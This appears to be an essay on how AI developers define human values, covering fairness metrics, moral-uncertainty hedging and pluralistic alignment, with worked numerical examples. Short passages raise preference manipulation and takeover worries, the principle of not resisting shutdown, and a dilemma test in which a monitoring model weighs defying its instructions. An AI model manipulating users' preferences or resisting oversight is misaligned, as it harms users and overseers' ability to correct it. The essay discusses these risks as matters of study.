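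People may not agree on the norms for a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that people with incompatible norms could often run separate systems, as long as the systems have little effect on anyone else. Hypothetical agreement helps less than it seems to, because somebody has to judge what people would agree to, and the girl's parents and her doctor might judge differently.

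Anyone can read and criticize written principles, but their best-known failure is vagueness. Klingefjord and colleagues list principles from a 2023 public consultation, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should not give advice." Everyone can endorse the first because it doesn't specify what the right thing is, and a chatbot that took the second literally could not help the girl at all. Spizzirri (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Specification Trap* about telling a model to be helpful and harmless. When helping someone could cause harm, the instruction describes the conflict without resolving it.

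### Values as criteria for choosing

Gabriel roughly defines values as facts about what is good or bad and about what kinds of things people ought to promote. Klingefjord and colleagues find this too vague to put into practice. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs one that is open, which is only a practical requirement. If they also look for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation, that criterion reflects something they care about for its own sake.

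In their trial, GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to in such choices and wrote the answers on a "values card". Card criteria for the abortion question included whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and whether it could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links, each showing that a majority judged one value wiser than another in a particular context.

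About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. These figures are impressive for a process that took most people about 15 minutes and covered abortion. But GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and the researchers had prompted it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who read a persuasive story and then approved the change may have been judging the story as much as the value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias their method.

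The definition is still an improvement for a developer, because two people can check whether a reply meets a criterion such as "encourages her to make her own choice", which they cannot easily do for "freedom". Replacing "warm" with a list of behaviours has the same advantage.

### How 94 papers defined values

In August 2026, Smart and colleagues published an audit of what alignment papers mean by values. They started with four highly cited papers, mostly about training models on human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited those four and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central topic. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values and specified whose they were.

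| Finding | Share of papers | Kappa between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 0.54 |
| Used preferences to stand for values | 82% | 0.47 |
| Used some form of utility maximization | 87% | 0.37 |
| Named no particular group whose values counted | 91% | 0.30 |
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% | 0.22 |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% | 0.13 |

The low kappas are a reason for some caution. The readers agreed on whether a paper defined values for 75% of papers, but they would have agreed on 67% if each had answered "no" for a random 79% of papers. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%.

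The main finding holds despite this weakness. If the 79% is an average of the two readers' answers, and they disagreed about a quarter of the papers, then both readers found no definition in roughly two-thirds of them. The finding about preferences has a different problem. Papers that cite well-known work on learning from preferences will tend to use preferences, so the audit describes that influential tradition better than it describes the whole field. It also covers nothing published after 2024.

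Some researchers in this tradition have been candid about what they measured. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which Smart and colleagues quote, says that the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

### The argument over fairness metrics

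A precise definition doesn't always end a dispute. Computer scientists have produced many exact definitions of fairness, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who support different definitions are really disagreeing about what fairness is.

Their main example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. An investigation found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups, because the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group reoffended.

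Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the first group has a higher rate of reoffending:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People scored as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders scored as high risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A high-risk score means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one. The developer could cut group A's false alarm rate to 10%, or 50 people, while still identifying 300 reoffenders. Then 86% of group A's high scores would be correct but only 60% of group B's, so the score would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Researchers have proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when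 the groups reoffend at different rates.

The two sides could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. One side cares most that a score means the same thing for everyone, and the other cares most about who suffers from the errors. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that this is a debate about values. They object to conducting it in mathematical terms because that hides the choice from the people it affects.

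Further definitions can move the dispute to another word. "Individual fairness" requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but people disagree about which similarities matter. If two applicants have the same exam results but one went to a much worse school, a university has to decide whether they are similar before it can apply the definition.

### Does the argument extend to human values?

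A developer who replaces revealed preferences with informed ones is measuring a different quantity, not measuring the same one more accurately. The developer has decided that what people would want on reflection matters more than what they choose now, and should defend that decision as a view about values.

Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. But the documents differed substantially on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

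Researchers also disagree about what "alignment" means. In a position paper, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish researchers who want models to do tasks reliably, those who want to prevent harm to society, and those who want to stop future systems from taking control. They argue that work towards one of these goals can hinder another. For example, a model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, which should please people worried about social harm, but people worried about a takeover may object because the model also becomes more capable.

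Whether more capable systems will deceive their developers is partly a factual question, so two people with the same values could answer it differently. The fairness debate is unusual because little factual disagreement remains once both sides have seen the numbers. In disputes about human values, researchers can still find out what people choose, whether they regret it, and whether their priorities resemble those of people in other countries.

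### Five constructs compared

| Construct | What evidence could settle the dispute | How much of it is about values | Who has standing to decide | Does measuring change the thing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Recordings of real episodes, used to test rival predictions | Little, until someone acts on the label | Scientists on the theory, and the person concerned on what the feeling means to them | Possibly, if people adopt the labels that others give them |
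| Wellbeing | Trials can show effects on mood, satisfaction and friendship, but not which matters most | Much of it | Each person for their own life, and the public for shared measures | Possibly, if the questions make people reconsider their lives |
| Personality | Tests of whether scores predict behaviour | Little in the science, more in choosing traits for a product | Psychologists on human traits, and users on how a chatbot should behave | In some models, because answering questions affects what they do next |
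| Harm | Evidence of what happened and what would have happened otherwise, once people agree on a default | Much of it, including the default and the theory of wellbeing | Legislators, courts and the people affected | Rarely for injuries, but official labels can change what people find offensive |
| Human values | Surveys and choices can show what people value, but not what they should value | Nearly all of it | Everyone the system affects | Often |

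The last column creates a particular difficulty for human values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes current preference training as optimizing a model against a static snapshot, because developers fix the data when they collect it while users and the world keep changing. The system may cause some of the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built to satisfy people's current preferences might shift or manipulate them. Other methods of learning have the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links revealed preferences to inferring goals from behaviour, and informed preferences to correcting for people's biases. Both kinds of preference can change after the developer has measured them.

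Not every such change is a distortion. In the moral graph trial, 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and many reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Anyone who thinks values improve with reflection will see this as a benefit. But it also means that the interview produced some of the values it recorded, and a different interviewer might have produced different ones.

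### What data could settle, and what they could not

In the dispute in the table's first cell, basic emotion theorists and constructionists could test their rival models of anger on new people. Either camp could lose without giving up anything it thinks is good or just. Both want to know how anger works, so they could agree beforehand on which results would count against each model.

Suppose a company must decide whether its content-moderation system should leave up a lawful post that frightens a minority group. The company has to weigh free expression against users' safety. If it surveyed a million people and found that 70% favoured removing the post, it would know what people think, but a defender of free speech could accept that figure and still argue that the majority is wrong.

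The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some conflicts between values have no correct answer. As Spizzirri explains the view, goods such as liberty, equality and mercy are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to weigh them, and so no right weights to discover.

This matters for alignment because many training methods represent values with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and prefers the higher one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy but risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose this person finds neither option better. A utility function can represent that only as a tie:

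u(stay) = u(move)

If the secure country then offered a slightly higher income, the tie would break:

u(move with higher income) > u(move) = u(stay)

If the original options had been tied, the person should now clearly prefer to move. Many people in this position would remain just as torn, so the options were not tied, and giving each option a single number cannot represent these people's preferences.

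Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, but those results don't prove Berlin right. A utilitarian could reply that happiness is the common scale, and that people who feel torn haven't yet worked out which choice would produce more of it. Berlin's defenders could answer that there is nothing left to work out. No survey or experiment would force either side to concede. Incommensurability is therefore a contested philosophical position, though Spizzirri treats it as an established result.

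Klingefjord and colleagues offer some evidence that real conflicts are rarer than Berlin's view might suggest. They think many apparent conflicts come from slogans or from people imagining different situations, and that a third value can often balance the other two, for example by showing when honesty matters more than tact. They had to leave a conflict unresolved only about 4% of the time. But the participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk to the girl. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a right could both want her to speak to a wise older person and still disagree about abortion.

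The difference also affects who should decide. Nobody needs to consult the public about whether anger has a core pattern, and a scientist whose theory fails isn't owed a compromise. Gabriel argues that morality is different because even someone who found the true moral theory would be unlikely to persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into powerful systems anyway would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. One candidate is human rights, which people in many traditions support for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support mainly forbid things. A right not to suffer violence would help the company decide about the frightening post only if the post were a threat.

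### Do scientific categories also serve purposes?

A philosopher of science could object that this contrast is overstated, because scientists also choose their categories to suit their purposes. Even the definition of height depends on what someone wants to know. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a kitchen designer who uses standing height may build a counter that a wheelchair user cannot reach. They quote the view that measurements "both reflect structure in the natural world, and impose structure upon it".

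Anger is more open to this objection than height. An evolutionary biologist may want a category that includes other primates, a therapist one that helps patients describe their lives, and a call centre one that predicts shouting. Suppose the experiment found that a core pattern made slightly better predictions about new people than the situational patterns did. Somebody would have to decide how much better it must be before anger counts as a distinct kind, and the answer might depend on what the category was for. Smart and colleagues make nearly the same point starting from human values, which they compare to emotions as Barrett understands them. On this view, each value is a category of highly varied instances that people form in particular cultures.

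Purposes influence which categories scientists use and how much error they accept, so some of the dispute about emotion would outlast any experiment. But once researchers have fixed their purpose, they can still find that the data don't support the category they wanted. A call centre that wants a vocal sign of anger, for example, may find that there isn't one. People who disagree about free expression and safety disagree about the purpose itself, so they can't fix it first and then use data to settle the dispute. Disputes about emotion and about human values therefore differ in how much remains once people agree on a purpose. For anger, most of the scientific questions remain and can be answered with data.

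### How Anthropic's constitution handles ethical words

AI companies have to write down some account of values even though philosophers haven't agreed on one. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude, and the company uses it in training.

The company defines some of its terms more precisely than others. It uses "safety" in a special sense, mainly to mean that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, for example by resisting being shut down. It ranks safety in this sense above ethics. An engineer could write tests for much of this definition, although "legitimate" would still need interpretation.

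Anthropic leaves its broader ethical terms much more open. According to Lawfare, it chooses to cultivate good judgement in Claude over giving it clear rules. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed list of correct values. *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's reason for using words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", which people normally reserve for humans. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human writing. In effect, the company relies on what these words already mean to people.

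This is a sensible response to some of the failures described above. A short list of definitions would not cover the situations a chatbot encounters, and many users would reject any single moral theory. In its announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. A model trained on the reasons for a principle is more likely to apply it sensibly to cases the writers didn't foresee.

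In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues discussed this strategy of asking a model to judge its own answers by words such as "good" or "wise". They thought it could work, but were concerned that outsiders would not know which values the model was using, and that nobody could ensure it had learned the best values in its training data rather than average or biased ones. A user who objects to Claude's idea of wisdom has no definition to dispute, unlike someone who objects to COMPAS's definition of recidivism.

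A model's judgement must also be consistent if people are to rely on it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine frontier models in three moral dilemmas. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions say to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act at once. Because both choices are defensible, the researchers scored only consistency. They described each dilemma at five levels of severity, using five wordings at each level that kept every morally relevant fact the same, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

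None of the models was consistent across all three dilemmas. In the most extreme case, with severity held constant, changing only the wording shifted how often a model chose a given action by 99 percentage points. The models had to make an immediate either-or decision, which a chatbot can often avoid. Still, a model that reverses its decision when someone rephrases the same facts is not applying a stable understanding of "good", whether ordinary or technical.

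More definitions would not remove the need for judgement, because the model would still have to decide when each one applied. OpenAI wrote detailed guides for conversations about emotional reliance and other sensitive subjects, but its clinicians still often disagreed about which responses were good.

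## Does it help to hedge across rival definitions?

A developer who can't find out which theory of wellbeing is right still has to decide what a chatbot should say to a lonely user. Anthropic leaves its broad ethical terms open and relies on the model's judgement. Another approach is to hedge by choosing an action that does acceptably under several rival definitions, giving more weight to the more credible ones. Philosophers have developed methods for hedging across moral theories, and a developer can use the same methods for theories of wellbeing.

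### Scoring three replies

Suppose the retired man tells the chatbot that he would rather talk to it than see his friends. The chatbot can affirm his choice, redirect him to his friends, or ask a question, such as what he used to enjoy about seeing them.

The standard procedure comes from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*. The developer lists the theories and gives each a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the theory is to be right. The developer then scores every option under every theory, multiplies each score by the theory's credence and adds up the results. With some illustrative scores and credences, this gives:

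| Reply | Hedonism (0.4) | Desire theory (0.3) | Objective list (0.3) | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Redirect | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |
| Ask | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |

Asking scores highest, at 6.7 (0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 7), although it isn't the best reply under any of the theories. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss a medical case in which choosing this kind of option seems right. A doctor, Susan, doesn't know which of two equally likely conditions her patient has. Two of her drugs would each cure one condition completely but kill a patient who has the other. A third drug would almost cure either condition. Susan should give the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

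Susan is unsure about a fact, whereas the developer is unsure about what is good for people. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should handle both kinds of uncertainty the same way. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) doubt this, partly because they think a person torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise rather than the best gamble.

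A developer who doesn't know what credences to assign could choose the reply whose lowest score is highest. Asking is also the best choice under this rule, because it never scores below 6.

### A parliament of theories

The developer could also hold an imaginary vote. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. Here the hedonists would have 40 seats, and the desire theorists and list theorists would have 30 each. If all the delegates voted for their favourite reply, affirming would beat redirecting by 70 to 30, and asking would get no votes.

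To encourage compromise, Newberry and Ord let the delegates bargain before they vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. A lottery could let even a small group get its way, so the others have a reason to bargain with it. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

If everyone votes for their favourite, the list theorists can expect a score of 4.1 by their own standard (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9), and the desire theorists can expect 5.8. If these two groups agree to vote for asking instead, asking wins by 60 to 40, and their expected scores rise to 5.0 and 6.4. The hedonists keep voting to affirm, but their expected score also rises, from 7.5 to 7.8, because the deal removes the risk of redirecting.

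However, removing a losing reply can change the winner. If the man has no friends left, the chatbot can only affirm or ask. The desire theorists then have nothing to trade away, so they vote to affirm, and asking now loses by 70 to 30. Newberry and Ord acknowledge a related defect. When delegates vote on pairs of options, they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Comparing scores across theories

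The expected score depends on how the theories' scales compare, which the theories don't specify. Multiplying all the objective-list scores by four gives affirming 8, redirecting 36 and asking 28. A list theorist could accept either set of numbers, because both put the replies in the same order and keep the gaps between them in the same proportions. But redirecting now has the highest expected score, at 13.3 compared with 13.0 for asking.

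The rule of choosing the reply with the highest worst score gives a different answer again. The answer is now affirming, which has a worst score of 7, compared with 6 for asking and 3 for redirecting. Raising the list theory's scores has led the developer to choose the reply that list theorists like least.

Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same thing, but no such conversion exists between a hedonist's scores and a list theorist's. Setting an exchange rate from a case on which two theories agree can also fail, as MacAskill and his co-authors show. Utilitarians count every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose that wellbeing is the number of years someone lives, that prioritarians take its square root, and that a drug will give each of two women nine more years. Both theories imply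 that saving both women is twice as good as saving one. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 9 points to a utilitarian and 1 to a prioritarian (√25 − √16). If they are 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but about 0.54 to the prioritarian (√73 − √64). The exchange rate therefore depends on whose lives the developer uses to set it.

In the chatbot example, asking has the highest expected score if the developer multiplies the list scores by any number between about 0.73 and 3.5. Publishing that range would be more informative than publishing only the top-scoring option, but the developer would still need a reason to think that the right multiplier falls within it.

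The problem is less serious for scientific disputes. Suppose a call centre gives a credence of 0.4 to the theory that a raised voice reliably signals anger. Sending a loud caller to experienced staff saves the company €10 if the theory is true and wastes €3 if it is false. The expected gain is €2.20 per call (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3). Emotion scientists disagree about how likely each outcome is, but both outcomes can be measured in euros. Hedging is therefore easier to defend for anger than for wellbeing, as long as everyone agrees on what the company is trying to achieve.

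### Repairs and their costs

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. If the best reply scores 1 and the worst 0, affirming narrowly beats asking, 0.70 to 0.68. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this rule gives too much weight to theories that sort everything into "fine" and "terrible". In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If she applies the rule across every decision she could face, lying counts as being as bad as the worst outcome in her utilitarian theory, 10 billion people living in agony. Under the rule, she should therefore refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

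Their own repair is variance normalization, which equalizes how widely each theory's scores spread. For every theory, the developer calculates

normalized score = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

and then weights the results by credence as before. They defend it as the method that gives each theory "equal say". A theory that scored every option the same would have no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being uniform. That distance turns out to be the standard deviation.

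In the chatbot example, variance normalization makes affirming win over asking, 0.34 to 0.28. Normalization shrinks the list theory's scores the most because they had the widest spread.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change this method's result. Suppose the developer adds a fourth reply, ending the conversation, and scores it 1 for hedonism, 1 for desire theory and 4 for the list theory. Under every theory, it scores lower than asking. Adding it widens the spread of the hedonist and desire scores, so normalization shrinks them more. Asking now beats affirming by 0.62 to 0.45. The developer could avoid this by normalizing over every conceivable reply, but nobody can list them all. MacAskill and his co-authors tentatively accept the defect as the lesser problem.

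Splitting one option into several near-copies can change the scores too. If "redirect" becomes "suggest phoning a friend" and "suggest visiting a friend", the developer has counted roughly the same reply twice. MacAskill and his co-authors solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two new replies share the size of the original, but someone has to decide the sizes. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects more generally that variance normalization and other methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices under every theory the person finds credible.

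Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid a common scale by imagining a market in which each theory has a representative, who controls a share of the resources in proportion to the theory's credence and may make deals with the others. Suppose the resource is ten evenings of conversation. Without a deal, the hedonist and desire representatives affirm on seven evenings and the list representative redirects on three. The method selects the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over this starting point. If evenings can't be split, the best deal is to ask on six and affirm on four, which gives average gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the list scores by four also multiplies the product by four for every possible deal, so the best deal stays the same.

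| Method | Choice with the original scores | Choice with list scores × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | Ask | Redirect |
| Best worst score | Ask | Affirm |
| Variance normalization | Affirm | Affirm |
| Parliament with bargaining | Ask | Ask |
| Bargain over ten evenings | Ask on six, affirm on four | Ask on six, affirm on four |

Rescaling doesn't affect the methods in the last three rows, but they don't all give the same answer. A developer who wanted the chatbot to affirm could get that answer by choosing a method that produces it. The developer should therefore choose the method before seeing which reply wins, and report whether other reasonable methods give the same answer.

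### Acting only on what survives

Researchers can hedge without credences or a common scale by running the same analysis with several defensible measures and acting only on conclusions that hold under all of them. For example, in *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), R. S. Kim analysed 351,734 English-language accounts to find out whether people who tell more complicated stories about their relationships also express stronger emotions.

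The accounts are Reddit posts from 2012 to 2023. Kim (2026), in *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)*, gives the formula for complexity:

complexity = 0.1 × variance of sentence length + transition words + 1.5 × reinterpretation phrases

Transition words include "but" and "because", and reinterpretation phrases include "I realized". Kim then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 10.

For emotion, Kim used VADER, a program that applies fixed rules to words to score text from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and summarized the sentence scores in three ways. A post whose four sentences score 0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0 has a net score of zero because the joy and the misery cancel out. The mean absolute score averages the numbers without their signs, giving 0.40. The root-mean-square score squares the numbers, averages them and takes the square root, giving a higher 0.57 because extreme sentences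 count for more.

| Summary of emotion | Correlation with complexity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the net score | −0.061 | 0.37% |
| Mean absolute score | 0.186 | 3.47% |
| Root-mean-square score | 0.220 | 4.85% |

With this many posts, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.002, so chance does not explain the change of sign. A researcher who used only the net score could have reported that complicated stories were very slightly less emotional, but would have reported that they were somewhat more emotional using either of the other measures.

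Complexity reveals little about emotion, explaining less than 5% of the variance under every measure. That would be reason enough for a companion-app company not to use complicated storytelling as a sign of distress. The direction of the relationship is not consistent across measures, so the company should not base anything on it.

Post length alone could also produce a small negative correlation between the complexity score and the net score. Longer posts contain more transition words, which raises their complexity score, and more sentences, which makes positive and negative scores more likely to cancel.

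A previous study of the same posts shows why researchers should check what a measure does before adding it to the list. *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives* (Kim, 2026) used a score called "affective intensity". According to the dataset's documentation, this score is 5 × (VADER score + 1), which runs from 0 for the most negative post possible to 10 for the most positive. It therefore measures how positive a post is rather than how intense. The study classified 2,223 posts as structurally elaborate but low in emotion. Their average score of 0.19 corresponds to −0.96 on VADER's scale, which is almost as negative as a post can be, so many of them were probably long accounts of misery.

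That study found almost no correlation between complexity and "intensity". *How Emotional Discrepancy Stopped Looking Like Error* reports the correlation as 0.009 and describes it as statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is actually about five standard errors from zero, though far too small to matter in practice.

### Measures that share a flaw

All of Kim's emotion scores come from VADER, which its developers designed for short social-media posts. Kim acknowledges that nobody has independently validated it for long personal narratives. If VADER scores sarcasm wrongly, every summary of its scores will contain the same mistake, so three measures based on VADER protect against error less than three independent ones would. Kim proposes comparing people's own reports, observers' judgements, language and physiological signals for the same episodes. These measures also have flaws, but they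 are less likely to have the same ones.

Requiring every measure to agree also makes researchers miss real effects. Suppose a chatbot helps people, and each of five measures has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If their errors are independent, all five will detect it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Adding a poor measure would lower that chance further without improving the test.

Sometimes no useful conclusion holds under every rival definition. If a trial found that a chatbot improved lonely people's moods and life satisfaction and increased the time they spent with friends, a developer could release it without choosing between theories of wellbeing. If it improved their moods but they saw less of their friends, the measures would conflict, and deciding whether to release it would require weighting them, and therefore a way of comparing the theories.

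### Credences, missing theories and bad blends

MacAskill and his co-authors deliberately do not say what credences people should have in moral theories. A forecaster can check whether it rained on 70% of the days that were given a 70% chance of rain, but there is no similar record for checking a credence in hedonism. A developer could survey philosophers, but the answers would depend on which philosophers took part.

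The developer can vary the credences to see how much they matter. If the credences for hedonism and desire theory stay in their ratio of 4 to 3 while the credence for the list theory changes, asking has the highest expected score whenever the list theory's credence is between 24% and 60%. People who disagree widely about the list theory could therefore accept the same reply, though someone who gives it only 20% should affirm instead. This range depends on the original scores, including the unsupported choice of scale.

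Hedging also ignores any theory that isn't on the list. Suppose someone argues that privacy is part of wellbeing, so a company's product should not probe into a man's friendships. The developer gives this view a credence of 0.2 and reduces the others in proportion. If affirming scores more than 1.6 points higher than asking under the new theory, affirming now has the higher expected score. A developer can reserve some credence for theories nobody has thought of, but can't know how the replies would score under them.

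Some compromises are worse than either side's first choice. Kaczmarek and his co-authors imagine giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another as floodwater rises. One moral theory favours blocking the first shaft and a rival favours blocking the second. Splitting the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, which both theories consider the worst outcome. A chatbot that affirmed the man's choice in one sentence and urged him to see his friends in the next might similarly fail him, leaving him confused and without comfort or company. The developer has to score the combined reply as a separate option rather than average the scores for its two halves.

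Training can combine rival definitions less visibly. Suppose a developer rewards a model for a weighted sum of users' moods, life satisfaction and hours with friends. A large enough improvement in mood can then offset the loss of every friend. A list theorist would reject that trade-off, and the developer might too. Before training on such a sum, the developer should work out which trade-offs it allows and check whether anyone would defend them.

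### When hedging differs from vagueness

Whether asking the lonely man a question avoids the issue depends on how the developer arrived at that reply. A company that tells its chatbot to "support users' wellbeing" hasn't hedged, because all three replies fit the instruction and a critic has nothing specific to dispute. A company that publishes its theories, credences and scores has committed itself to claims that critics can challenge. For example, a critic can argue that asking deserves a 4 under hedonism, because a man who wants comfort may find the question irritating. That change would lower its expected score to 5.5, and affirming would then score highest.

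The man's answer may also help the developer score the options more accurately under each theory of wellbeing, which a vague reply wouldn't do. If he says that he misses his friends but is embarrassed to call them after so long, redirecting him would satisfy one of his own desires, so its score under desire theory should rise. If he says that they bullied him, its score under the list theory should fall, because those friendships may not have been good for him. His answer can't show which theory is right. Once he has answered, the chatbot has to act on what it learned, because asking more questions would only put off the decision.

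## Can one system serve several definitions at once?

A chatbot that hedges gives the lonely man a single reply, chosen because it is acceptable under several theories of wellbeing. A pluralist chatbot keeps the theories separate, and might tell him what each one implies or answer from whichever he prefers. Whether pluralism makes sense depends partly on why the definitions conflict. Scientists may not have settled a question, or people may care about different things.

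### Rival theories and rival values

The philosopher Hasok Chang argues for pluralism in science in *Is Water H2O?* (2012). Chang describes science as a collection of "systems of practice", each a coherent set of activities, such as measuring and classifying, that scientists carry out for particular aims. Chang argues that chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, too early. The phlogiston theory offered an explanation of why metals resemble one another, which the new oxygen theory lacked.

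Keeping several systems protects a field if its preferred one fails, and each system may achieve aims that the others can't. Scientists can also combine systems. Satellite navigation, one of Chang's examples, uses Newtonian mechanics for the orbits, quantum physics for the clocks and relativity to correct them.

A developer of anger software who followed Chang would record callers' tone, their own reports of how they felt and what had happened to them as three separate measures, instead of merging them into one anger score. Basic emotion theorists and constructionists could both use the results. A system of practice still has to achieve something, so the developer could drop tone if it turned out to predict nothing the company cared about.

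Pluralism about values has a different basis, such as Berlin's view that some real goods conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. No trial will rule out the objective-list theory of wellbeing, so a developer can't treat it as a hypothesis to keep only until the data come in. Under value pluralism, a developer should instead give people who hold different values answers that each can use.

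The number of people who hold a value also matters, at least for questions of fairness, but a headcount doesn't settle a scientific question. If half of all emotion researchers thought a raised voice signals anger, it would be absurd to build a detector that applied their theory to half the calls.

### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can be pluralistic. Suppose the lonely man asks, "Is it bad for me to prefer talking to you to seeing my friends?" The developer has asked 100 people the same question. Fifty said no, because he enjoys it. Thirty said yes, because he is losing his friends. Twenty said it depends on what he wants from life. If the developer keeps only the most common answer, the chatbot will be trained to say no every time.

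Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. The developer collects answers, groups those expressing the same view, removes unreasonable ones and trains the model to cover the rest in one response. The man would read all three answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also stating how much support each has, since a bare list can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.

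Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a view that someone specifies. If the man or the company chose the objective-list theory, the chatbot would say yes and explain the value of friendship.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does:

model's probability of an answer ≈ share of people who give it

Over 1,000 conversations, the chatbot would say no about 500 times, yes 300 times and "it depends" 200 times. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the man would get one answer picked at random and wouldn't know that others existed.

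### Training on disagreement

To build a distributional model, developers can train on the full spread of raters' labels. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is

penalty = −Σ (share of raters giving an answer × ln of the model's probability for it)

If the model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%, its penalty is 1.03, the lowest possible for this question. A model that puts 90% on "no" and 5% on each of the others has a penalty of 1.55. If the developer had first reduced the labels to the majority answer, the same formula would reward overconfidence. A model that put 90% on "no" would have a penalty of 0.11, while one that put 50% on it would have a penalty of 0.69.

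The spread shows how many people disagree but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers choose explicitly whose judgement counts. Its method keeps every rater's labels separate and trains a model to predict how each rater would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance half women and half men. The program draws many such juries from the pool of raters, predicts each juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

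Suppose that 20 of the 100 raters are over 65, and that 14 of them said the man's preference was bad for him, 4 said it wasn't and 2 said it depends. If half of a jury is drawn from this group, an average of 45% of jurors would say yes and 39% no, so the most common answer would change from no to yes without any rater changing their answer.

| Method | Output for the 50/30/20 question |
|---|---|
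| Majority vote | "No", every time |
| Overton pluralism | One response that gives all three answers |
| Steerable pluralism, set to the objective list | "Yes", every time |
| Distributional pluralism | "No" in 50% of conversations, "yes" in 30%, "it depends" in 20% |
| Training on the spread of labels | An estimate of 50%, 30% and 20%, which the developer can show or sample from |
| Jury learning, half the jurors over 65 | "Yes", if the most common answer wins |

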